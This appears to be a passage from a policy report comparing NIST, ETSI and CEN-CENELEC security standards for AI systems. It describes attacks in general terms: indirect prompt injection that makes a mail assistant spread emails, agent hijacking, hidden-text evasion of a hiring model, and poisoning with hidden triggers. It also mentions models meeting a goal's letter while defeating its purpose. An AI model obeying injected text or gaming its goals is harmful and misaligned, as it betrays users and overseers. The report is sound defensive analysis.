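A manager might first use the Cyber AI Profile to decide which security outcomes matter most, then turn to an overlay for the controls that would achieve them. For example, a bank that extended the Cybersecurity Framework's hardware inventory to AI would also list its models, their training data and the outside services they call. Without that list, the bank could not tell which systems to check after learning that someone had tampered with a popular free model.

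The preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues describes three sources of risk: the security of AI systems, attackers who use AI, and defenders who use AI. Only the first overlaps with the overlays. NIST calls the draft a community profile because it applies the framework to interests that many organisations share. NIST has published other community profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

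NIST discussed the draft with government, industry and academia in January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists the themes of the January discussion. Participants raised the stability of the profile over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy, and offered ideas for specific guidance and worked use cases. Stability is hard to combine with specific guidance, because a profile that names particular attacks and tools will soon need revision, while a general one gives little help to the person configuring a system. One way to address this is to publish the overlays separately, so that NIST can revise a volume on agents without changing the profile. NIST had planned a fuller public draft of the profile for 2026, but the project's page still describes comments as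 under review.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is broader still. It lists being "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and recommends that organisations evaluate and document it, but does not specify which access rights to remove or what to scan. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that NIST designed the profile to complement the framework, which also covers bias and fairness, among other matters. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* notes that the overlays should also support the framework's adoption. An organisation that has used the framework to decide that a hiring model needs protection can then use an overlay to choose the controls.

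SP 800-218A is for model developers. It extends NIST's practices for secure software development to the parts of an AI model that other software lacks, mainly its training data and its weights (the numerical parameters it has learned). A developer who already controls who can edit source code would protect the weights in a similar way. SP 800-218A also adds a practice of checking the integrity of data before training on it, to guard against poisoning. It covers only development, so it offers little to a company that merely uses a finished model. The planned overlay for developers would map SP 800-53 controls to these practices and to AI 800-1, a separate draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

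### The attack taxonomy and the limits of known defences

The overlays depend most heavily on NIST AI 100-2e2025, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on AI and the defences against them. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier. Data poisoning is NISTAML.013, for example, and evasion is NISTAML.022. These identifiers let NIST record in an overlay exactly which attack a control is supposed to address, even where other documents use different names. (The taxonomy has "model extraction" for what this report calls model theft.)

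The taxonomy also describes the weaknesses of each defence, which are substantial for prompt injection. Developers can train a model to refuse hostile requests, but Vassilev and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the models of the time remained "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection despite a growing number of proposed defences.

Other defences operate outside the model. A company can use a second model to screen inputs and outputs, but attackers can target that model too, and both models may fail on the same inputs. The company can also reword each request before it reaches the main model, though this may make the answers worse. Or it can run several altered copies of the request and combine the answers, which takes several queries for each one a customer makes. In each case the company pays for the defence on every request, including the great majority that are harmless.

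Testing has limits as well. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test. A company that tests a model only before launch therefore has little basis for calling it secure a year later. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuing to evaluate models after deployment. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update the security of AI systems continuously.

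Indirect prompt injection can spread from one assistant to another. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email with instructions for a mail assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Developers have tried training models to trust some sources more than others, marking outside text as untrusted, and filtering instructions out of it. None of these measures completely separates instructions from other text.

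Given these weaknesses, the most useful advice in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is to design systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. A company with a mail assistant would assume that the assistant will one day try to forward the invoices, and would decide in advance what it can access and where it can send data. These are access control decisions, which SP 800-53 already covers in detail.

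On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and gives them their own index. The January outline uses the 2025 identifiers, so NIST may have to redo some of the mapping before it finishes the overlays.

### Security for AI agents

Agents need separate attention because an attacker who fools one may get it to make a payment or delete a database, while a fooled chatbot gives a bad answer. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026), an early step in which the agency asks outsiders what they know before it drafts anything. NIST (2026) invited developers, users and security researchers to send examples and recommendations by 9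 March when it announced the request. It asked, among other things, how to limit what a running agent can access and how to monitor it.

ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can have the same faults in authentication or memory management as other software. Agents also face risks that come from the model, such as hijacking, in which an attacker's text redirects the agent to a different task.

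*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply to agents but need adaptation. Commenters also wanted the government to promote standards, offer guidance on putting security into practice and help organisations share information. People choose whether to answer such a request, and many who do have products or methods to promote, so the summary reflects the views of interested parties. It supports NIST's general approach but does not settle which controls need to change.

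NIST has since published several documents related to agents, but none is an overlay. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation. Managing agents' identities matters because an agent that works through its user's account leaves records that look like the user's own, so investigators may be unable to tell whether an employee or the agent sent a file.

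Other work covers incident response. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61, NIST's existing guide to incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports on a May workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants, and lists updating SP 800-61 as future work. As with the overlays, NIST keeps the general document and adds what is particular to AI.

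### Reusing the old catalogue

NIST's case for reuse is largely practical. Many organisations already run SP 800-53 controls and have staff who can plan them and check that they work. An agency that adopts a hiring model can give the AC-6 work to the team that manages its other accounts, and an assessor can examine the result in the next regular review. A new standard would need new training, new assessors and probably a new budget. Pillitteri described the aim as adding to what organisations have, "not a rip and replace". Reuse also makes sense for security, because an organisation that bought special AI defences but neglected its servers would still be open to ordinary theft of its models.

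SP 800-53 already included several controls relevant to AI before the overlays project began. Those that NIST lists as candidates for the predictive AI overlay include input validation, output filtering and records of where components came from. They also include differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an outsider can learn little about any one person's record, and which helps against membership inference.

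Even so, many of the catalogue's controls govern what people and programs may do around a system, and a model can fail while all of those controls are working. Suppose an applicant learns that the hiring model favours certain phrases and adds them to a CV in white text. The applicant is allowed to upload a CV, and the file is in the right format and contains no malicious code. This attack, called evasion, leads the model to give a poor candidate a high score even though it is running as its developer built it.

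NIST links four of its 11 worked controls to evasion. They cover analysing the effects of changes, modelling threats, setting quality metrics and reusing information about past threats. Only the control on quality metrics, SA-15(1), comes close to testing how the model behaves. The original control requires developers to define measures of quality at the start and show that they have met them. NIST suggests including resilience against known attacks among these measures, and expects organisations not to deploy models that fall short. But each organisation chooses its own measure and pass mark, so two companies could both say they had applied the control even if one required its hiring model to resist 95% of a set of doctored CVs and the other required only half.

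Another of the worked controls, SI-3(8) on detecting unauthorised commands, shows how an analogy with older attacks can mislead. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as organisations detect SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form. That can work for a predictive model, because database and system commands have a fixed syntax that a program can recognise. But a hostile instruction to a language model may be an ordinary English sentence, so NIST will need a different approach for the generative AI overlay.

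The method also misses failures that involve no attacker, because NIST selects controls by starting from Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which leaves out ordinary design flaws and inaccuracy. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI*, NIST noted in its request for information on agents that models can behave harmfully without hostile input, for instance by meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The omission is defensible in a document about attacks, and SC 27 made a similar choice in ISO/IEC 27090. But an organisation investigating a strange action by an agent will often not know at first whether an attacker was involved, and will need controls that work in both cases.

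In its January outline, NIST asks reviewers to point out gaps and propose controls that SP 800-53 does not contain. The critics will have a good case if the first public draft only adds discussion to existing controls, as the 11 examples mostly do. Including new controls on model behaviour would make their objection much weaker.

Reusing existing controls is more promising for agents, because limiting the damage matters as much as preventing the mistake. An agent that only reads invoices should not be able to pay them, and least privilege is enough to enforce that. But if an agent's job is to pay invoices, an attacker who hijacks it can make payments too. For this case, SP 800-53 has the control enhancement AC-3(2), which requires two people to authorise certain actions. It would stop a hijacked agent from paying a false invoice, provided that the approvers read what they are approving.

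## ETSI: baseline security requirements for AI

ETSI wrote EN 304 223 for anyone who builds or runs an AI system outside pure research, whatever other security standards they follow, whereas NIST wrote its overlays for organisations that already have SP 800-53 in place. The ETSI standard is 16 pages long and free to download, with 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. Nearly all the provisions come from a UK government code of practice, which developed from security agencies' advice.

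### From agency advice to a European Standard

| Document | Date | Wording | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | November 2023 | Advice | Voluntary; agencies from 18 countries endorsed it |
| Draft UK Code of Practice | May 2024 | 12 principles, with "shall" and "should" provisions | Draft for consultation |
| UK Code of Practice | January 2025 | 13 principles and 72 provisions | Voluntary government code |
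| TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Almost the same provisions; 21 normative references | ETSI Technical Specification |
| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Almost the same provisions; no normative references | European Standard, which national standards bodies have to adopt |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the original guidelines with partner agencies. The guidelines were mainly for companies whose AI systems use a hosted model or an outside service (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). They contained only advice, so nobody could claim conformity with them.

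The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then rewrote the advice as provisions. The first draft, in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, still quoted the guidelines at length on matters such as a model's size and how easy it is to interpret. The final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), sets out the provisions without these quotations. It defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so the word binds only organisations that choose to follow the Code.

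DSIT took the Code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast, according to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). ETSI finished TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after DSIT published the Code. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, but the two are not directly comparable because ETSI started from a text the UK government had already drafted and consulted on.

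ETSI (2025) kept the Code's provisions almost word for word in the Technical Specification and added notes on how its roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. It left out DSIT's advice to treat the Code as an addendum to a separate UK code on software security.

ETSI also listed 21 documents as normative references, with ISO/IEC 27001 first. The others included an Amazon white paper and a beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so on a literal reading a developer needed both to apply the specification. ETSI made all 21 informative in the European Standard, so organisations no longer need to read them to conform, though the provisions hardly changed.

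The change in legal standing was larger. National standards bodies did not have to adopt the Technical Specification. They considered the European Standard in a three-month approval procedure that ended on 8 December 2025, and had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The Estonian version took effect on 31 December 2025. Compliance remains voluntary for companies.

When DSIT (2025) published its Code, it announced that it planned to update the Code to match the ETSI standard. The standard still contains wording borrowed from the Code. Its definition of end-users refers to "the voluntary Code", which the standard doesn't mention anywhere else.

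### What changed after the UK consultation

Most of the substantive changes came between the UK's draft and its final Code, after a consultation in which respondents broadly favoured the plan. DSIT loosened several provisions. The draft required organisations to review their security awareness material at least every six months, but DSIT removed all such time limits so that the Code would not be "overly prescriptive". It changed "shall" to "should" in the provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state. It also removed a recommendation to use red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.

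The draft also required developers to validate that training data from public sources would not compromise their security, but the final Code instead requires them to document where the data came from. This duty is weaker but more realistic, since poisoned data is so hard to detect that few developers could have met the original requirement.

The change to access control is harder to defend. In the draft, developers and operators had to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models, data and training pipelines. Now they have to evaluate their access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures. An organisation could do that by writing a report, without putting any of the measures in place. Separate provisions on protecting sensitive data and securing assets reduce the problem, but they are no more specific.

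DSIT also made some provisions stricter. The draft only recommended that developers record cryptographic hashes in their documentation. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Developers now have to release hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that a company downloading a model can check that it has the original. This check can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash. Logging is now required rather than recommended, though it covers "system and user actions" instead of all inputs and outputs.

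The final Code adds a principle on the end of a system's life. An organisation that retires a model must involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

### ETSI's committee and its earlier reports

ETSI had been working on AI security for more than four years when the Code appeared. An industry group within ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* in December 2020 and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* in August 2021. The UK government led the work on data supply chains, a problem the Code later addressed in its provisions on training data. Both reports carry a disclaimer that they represent the views of the group's members and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

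ETSI now has a full technical committee on securing AI. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists the committee's publications and current projects. Scott Cadzow chairs the committee and co-wrote the 2023 study for ENISA. In July 2024 the committee published two Technical Reports: a new edition of *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (ETSI, 2024), on defences, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (ETSI, 2024).

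The committee has also tried an approach closer to NIST's. ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence; Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2025), published a month before TS 104 223, applies an existing set of general security controls to AI. Of the two, only TS 104 223, which sets a new baseline, became a European Standard.

### Five phases and 13 principles

ETSI groups the principles by five phases of an AI system's life and maps the phases to the life cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. Four provisions contain both a requirement and a recommendation, so the table counts them separately.

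| Phase | Principles | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 21 | 9 | 1 |
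| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 45 | 23 | 4 |

ETSI is strictest about preparation and more lenient about checking how a model behaves. All six supply chain provisions are requirements, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring are. Developers must test a system before releasing it, but ETSI only recommends that they use independent testers, check whether the outputs reveal non-public details of the model or its training data, and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again.

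ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. Unread logs help investigators only after someone has noticed an attack by other means.

None of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection by name, even though ETSI gives indirect prompt injection as one of its reasons for writing the standard. Several are still relevant to it, and the most useful is probably 5.1.2-6, which requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This is the same principle of least privilege as in NIST's AC-6.

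### Who has to do what

ETSI gives duties to three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control permissions for the data and protect its integrity. One organisation can have several roles.

Suppose a hospital buys an appointments chatbot from a software company, which built it by adapting a free model. The software company is the developer, so it has to rerun evaluations of the free model rather than rely on published results, test the finished chatbot, and provide security updates where possible. The hospital is the system operator, so it has to test the chatbot before patients use it, log what happens, and plan how to recover from attacks on AI systems. It is probably also the custodian of the patient records that the chatbot consults. If the hospital later retrains the model on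 its own records, it becomes a developer as well.

The standard also requires the software company to tell the hospital about any threat it finds but can't resolve, and the hospital to tell the chatbot's users. For example, the company might know that hidden text in an uploaded referral letter can mislead the chatbot. Once warned, the hospital could stop the chatbot from reading uploaded letters. Neither ISO/IEC 27090 nor NIST's draft overlays set a comparable duty between companies, since both are voluntary guidance.

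ETSI treats end-users and affected entities mainly as groups to protect. Operators must tell end-users how the system uses their data, what its limitations are and when a security update matters to them. ETSI also recommends that developers and operators support both groups during and after an incident.

The roles still have some rough edges:

- Provision 5.2.1-4 requires end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access. The 2024 draft had excused end-users from implementing anything. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot has little means of complying, so the duty makes more sense for a hospital's employees.
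- ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably meaning those affected indirectly. On that wording, a job applicant rejected by a hiring model belongs to neither protected group, because the applicant doesn't use the model and its decision affects them directly.
- The heading of Principle 7 names data custodians, but none of its provisions gives them a task. This is probably a leftover from the draft, where the principle included duties concerning public training data.
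- A company that only sells or hosts other people's models fits none of the three main roles clearly. DSIT's Code says that such vendors are unlikely to be in scope, although an attacker could use them to spread a tampered model.

### A precise provision and a broad one

The provisions on public training data are among the most concrete. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The next provision recommends recording at least "the URL of the scraped page, and the date/time the data was obtained".

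The date matters because web pages change. An attacker might insert false medical advice into an online encyclopedia, and an editor might remove it two hours later. If someone reports the attack a year afterwards, the address alone shows only that the page is in the training data, but a developer who also recorded the time can tell whether the copy dates from those two hours. ETSI gives this as the purpose of the record, and says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. The record makes poisoning easier to repair but doesn't prevent it. It also helps fill the gap in data traceability that Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023.

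ETSI recommends the most useful detail but does not require it. A developer who wrote "public web pages, collected by our own crawler in 2025, used for initial training" might well meet the requirement but still could not answer the question about the encyclopedia.

Provision 5.1.2-2, by contrast, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". DSIT added it after a few consultation respondents suggested the wording. ETSI does not specify which attacks the system must withstand, how determined the attacker is, or how often the system may fail. Read literally, the provision may be impossible for anyone running a language model to meet. Vassilev and colleagues described the models of early 2025 as highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

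ETSI almost certainly did not intend the literal reading, because it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls people apply. That warning is a better guide than the announcement of the standard, in which Cadzow said that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*).

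A more workable reading is that developers must show which attacks they considered and what they did about each. Under that reading, two organisations with very different levels of resistance could both claim conformity. NIST's control on quality metrics has the same weakness, but it at least requires the developer to define a measure.

### References to older standards

ETSI lists related documents at the start of 11 of the 13 principles. The OWASP AI Exchange appears in 10 of these lists, but ISO/IEC 27001 appears in only one, under Principle 3, on threats and risks. The other listed documents are mostly guidance from government agencies and frameworks from companies. ETSI cites neither ISO/IEC 27002 nor SP 800-53, the two main catalogues of conventional security controls.

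These lists are of limited use because they don't show which part of a document relates to which provision. Some entries are also out of date. For example, ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST published the next edition nine months before ETSI adopted the standard.

Principle 3 is the part of ETSI's baseline requirements closest to ISO/IEC 27001. Developers and operators have to analyse threats and manage the risks, and do so again when they change a setting. Operators then have to apply controls, but they can consider cost and their own tolerance of risk, so a company willing to accept more risk can do less and still conform. ISO/IEC 27001 allows similar choices but makes them easier to examine because, unlike ETSI, it requires a named manager to accept the remaining risk and the organisation to justify each control it leaves out.

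### What a free-standing baseline gains and loses

The main advantage of a free-standing baseline is that people can use it straight away. A five-person start-up can read EN 304 223 in an afternoon without buying another standard or setting up a management system. A hospital can name it in a supplier contract, and ETSI recommends that developers and operators ensure their outside providers follow it. The provisions also apply to the AI system itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may not cover the product a customer is buying. Because EN 304 223 has no normative references, a new edition of another standard can't change what it requires.

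EN 304 223 covers ordinary security only briefly. It has no provisions on screening staff, locking server rooms or encrypting stored data. Principle 7 requires "secure software supply chain processes" without specifying any. The UK government could be brief on these subjects because it had other codes for them. In its 2024 draft, DSIT expected organisations to follow its codes on software and on cyber governance as a minimum. ETSI removed the reference to those codes and did not replace it with another general standard.

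The standard also depends more on existing security practice than its references suggest. ETSI requires organisations to include AI in their "cyber security training programme", and to assess outside components in line with "existing software development processes". Both requirements rely on a security programme that the standard never defines. A large bank has one, but the five-person start-up may not. The start-up could work through all 72 provisions and still run its chatbot on a badly maintained server. An assessor might object that it had not met Principle 5, which requires it to secure its assets, but could not identify a specific control it had missed.

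Organisations that already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will find that many of the provisions overlap with that standard. They already keep an inventory of assets, check suppliers and plan for incidents, but they have to work out for themselves what AI adds to each task. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), ETSI has done some of this work for other documents by mapping the requirements to Singapore's AI security guidelines and to NIST's profile for AI, though the NIST mapping will need revision if the profile changes before NIST finishes it.

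On balance, the baseline works best as an addition to a general security programme, which is how DSIT originally presented it. A small developer without one also needs guidance on ordinary security, such as ISO/IEC 27002 or a simpler national scheme.

### The implementation guide

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) is more than four times as long as the standard and gives examples of how to meet each of the 72 provisions. DSIT commissioned the original guide because respondents to its consultation wanted more detail, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the author was John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos who also helps lead OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. Officials from DSIT and NCSC reviewed each version.

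The examples follow several fictional organisations, including a hospital with a chatbot for health advice and appointments, a software company with a fraud detection system, and a law firm that combines an openly available language model with confidential case files. This variety is useful because the same provision can require quite different work from each organisation. To protect sensitive data, the law firm might keep each client's files separate so that the model can't reveal one client's case details to another. The fraud detection company might worry more about criminals learning which transactions its model doesn't flag.

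DSIT also put material it thought too prescriptive for the Code in the guide. For example, the 2024 draft required developers to list possible attackers' motives and attack routes. This is now advice in the guide.

The guide is a Technical Report, so it contains no "shall" provisions, and ETSI describes its examples as non-exhaustive. A company can conform without following an example, and following one doesn't prove conformity. ETSI published the guide in May 2025, so it refers to the Technical Specification, but readers can still use it with the European Standard, which kept the same provision numbers.

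ETSI plans a further report, TR 104 159, on generative AI. ETSI says it will cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality, and will be more prescriptive where necessary. Many of these topics lie outside security. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a Technical Specification published in May, extends the committee's work to the machines that models run on.

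### Checking conformity

EN 304 223 refers readers to another Technical Specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against its provisions. According to the news site wired-gov, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216 in January 2026, the month after it published EN 304 223.

ETSI previously took a similar approach to consumer devices that connect to the internet. It wrote a baseline standard and then a separate specification, TS 103 701, for assessing products against it. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security values the specification because it makes test results comparable. Without a shared method, two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same product, and a buyer would have no way to choose between them.

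For AI, the wording of the provisions suggests what an assessor could inspect and what they could test.

| Requirement | What an assessor could inspect | What an assessor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Release hashes for model components (5.2.4-1.2) | The published hashes | Download a component, compute its hash and compare the two |
| Document the sources of public training data (5.2.4-2) | The developer's records | Pick items from the training data at random and trace each to its source |
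| Apply controls against attacks through a programming interface (5.2.2-2) | The settings, such as limits on queries | Send more queries than the limit allows |
| Create, test and maintain an incident plan (5.2.2-5) | The plan and records of past exercises | Run an exercise and watch what staff do |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Design documents and earlier test results | Attack the system, using an agreed set of attacks and a pass mark |

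An assessor could check the first four today. The last depends on choices that ETSI left open in the standard, so TS 104 216 would have to specify the attacks and the pass mark, or require only evidence that the developer ran some tests. A fixed set of attacks would make results comparable, but developers could train their models against those specific attacks and leave the models vulnerable to others.

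Consumer devices were an easier case than AI. Their baseline focuses on basic weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, and a tester can check in minutes whether a camera accepts "admin" as a password. Some AI failures, such as a missing hash, are just as simple to check. Resistance to hostile inputs is harder to test and is probably more important for most buyers.

The earlier case also suggests that voluntary provisions can lead to regulation. The UK published a voluntary code for consumer devices in 2018 and later built on it to set compulsory security requirements. DSIT has said it will work with interested parties to decide whether AI needs regulation too. If the UK does regulate AI, provisions such as 5.1.2-2 will need tighter wording, because a regulator would have to prove that a company had broken them.

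Adoption as a European Standard does not by itself give EN 304 223 a legal role in the EU. ETSI says the new status brings alignment with the AI Act, and ETSI (2025) has compared its work programme with the Act to look for gaps. But the Estonian catalogue entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation that it supports. CEN and CENELEC were given the job of writing a cyber security standard for the AI Act.

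## CEN and CENELEC: a cyber security standard for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be secure, and CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to help companies show that they comply. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers many of the same attacks, but ETSI did not write it in response to the European Commission's request for standards under the Act. A standard written in response to that request can gain a legal effect that the ISO/IEC, NIST and ETSI documents lack.

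The duty covers high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, and systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that sells its own model for screening CVs is therefore the provider of a high-risk system.

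### From Article 15 to a presumption of conformity

The Act sets out what providers must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. The process has seven steps.

1. The Act imposes a broad requirement. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.
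2. The Commission requests standards. It sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The European Commission lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cyber security.
3. The joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and Working Group 5 handles cyber security. Commission officials attend meetings to check that the text fits the Act, but they do not write it.
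4. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies vote on it, and anyone in a member country can comment, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for JTC 21.
5. JTC 21 deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard matches the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
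7. From then on, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that the CV-screening model is easy to manipulate. If the provider followed a cited standard, the regulator has to show that the system breaks the law anyway. If not, the provider has to show that its own measures satisfy Article 15(5). Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the provider can take this route, but it is more work and the outcome is less certain.

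So far one standard for the Act, EN 18286, has completed all seven steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission asked for it because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

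National bodies rejected the first version of EN 18286. According to ETUC's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few of them voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. National bodies and others sent 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 revised the text. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

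| Step | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18282 (cyber security) |
|---|---|---|
| End of public enquiry | Late January 2026; draft rejected | Mid-July 2026; no public result |
| Formal vote | Closed by 11 June 2026 | Not needed if the enquiry was positive |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet possible |

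### What prEN 18282 asks a provider to do

The current text is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from May 2026. Only the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions are free to read. The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, and the annexes are in the paid version, which DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists from €149.80. The headings of those clauses still show the order of work, which might go as follows for the company with the CV-screening model.

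1. The company describes the relevant circumstances (clause 6), including what the model is for, where it runs and which assets need protection. Annex D lists assets specific to AI. It is normative, so the company has to take it into account.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities (clause 7). For instance, the model might read text in a CV that a human recruiter cannot see.
3. It identifies threats (clause 8), such as an applicant who adds favourable phrases in white text.
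4. It determines which risks matter (clause 9), based on how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do, and decides which risks it can accept.
5. It selects and implements measures (clause 10).
6. It tests the system (clause 11), and tests it again at certain points in the life cycle.
7. It documents all of this (clause 12), and writes security information into the instructions for use.

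This resembles the risk process in ISO/IEC 27001, but it is designed to feed into the wider risk management that the Act requires, for which JTC 21 is writing another standard, prEN 18228. A provider will therefore need at least two standards to handle one security risk, and neither is finished. JTC 21 also plans a technical report on how its standards fit together, though CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that the report will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

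### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, the central clause of the draft, pairs each of the five attacks and weaknesses in Article 15(5) with each of the Act's five verbs, which gives a grid of 25 entries. The row and column headings in the table below follow the draft, but the entries are illustrations for the CV-screening model.

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
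|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (10.1) | Accept training CVs only from known sources | Look for odd patterns in new data | Pause retraining | Remove the bad records and retrain | Have recruiters review a sample of rejections |
| Model poisoning (10.2) | Check the hash of a downloaded model | Test for hidden triggers | Take the model out of service | Install a clean copy | Limit which systems the model can reach |
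| Evasion (10.3) | Strip hidden text from CVs | Compare the file's text with the visible page | Send suspect CVs to a recruiter | Retrain on doctored examples | Require a person to approve each shortlist |
| Confidentiality attacks (10.4) | Show a rank instead of an exact score | Watch for repeated probing | Block the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Cap each customer's queries |
| Model flaws (10.5) | Review the design before training | Try unusual inputs | Switch off the affected feature | Correct the fault and retrain | Keep a manual process as a fallback |

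CEN and CENELEC use "control" more narrowly than other security standards do. Their general word is "measure", and they reserve "control" for measures that limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. The last column covers attacks that have succeeded or may succeed again.

The grid's main strength is that it makes a provider plan for attacks that prevention fails to stop. Detection has its own heading for every attack, whereas ETSI only recommends that operators analyse their logs. The grid also separates responding from resolving, which is useful when planning for poisoning attacks. Pausing the model takes minutes, but finding the bad data and retraining may take weeks, and a company that has planned only for the pause could be without its product for a long time.

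Not every entry will suit every system, and under the scope, these measures apply only "where appropriate". For example, a small company that downloads a finished model can do little to stop someone from poisoning the model's original training data. The entries are also short, with Clause 10 covering all 25 in about 12 pages.

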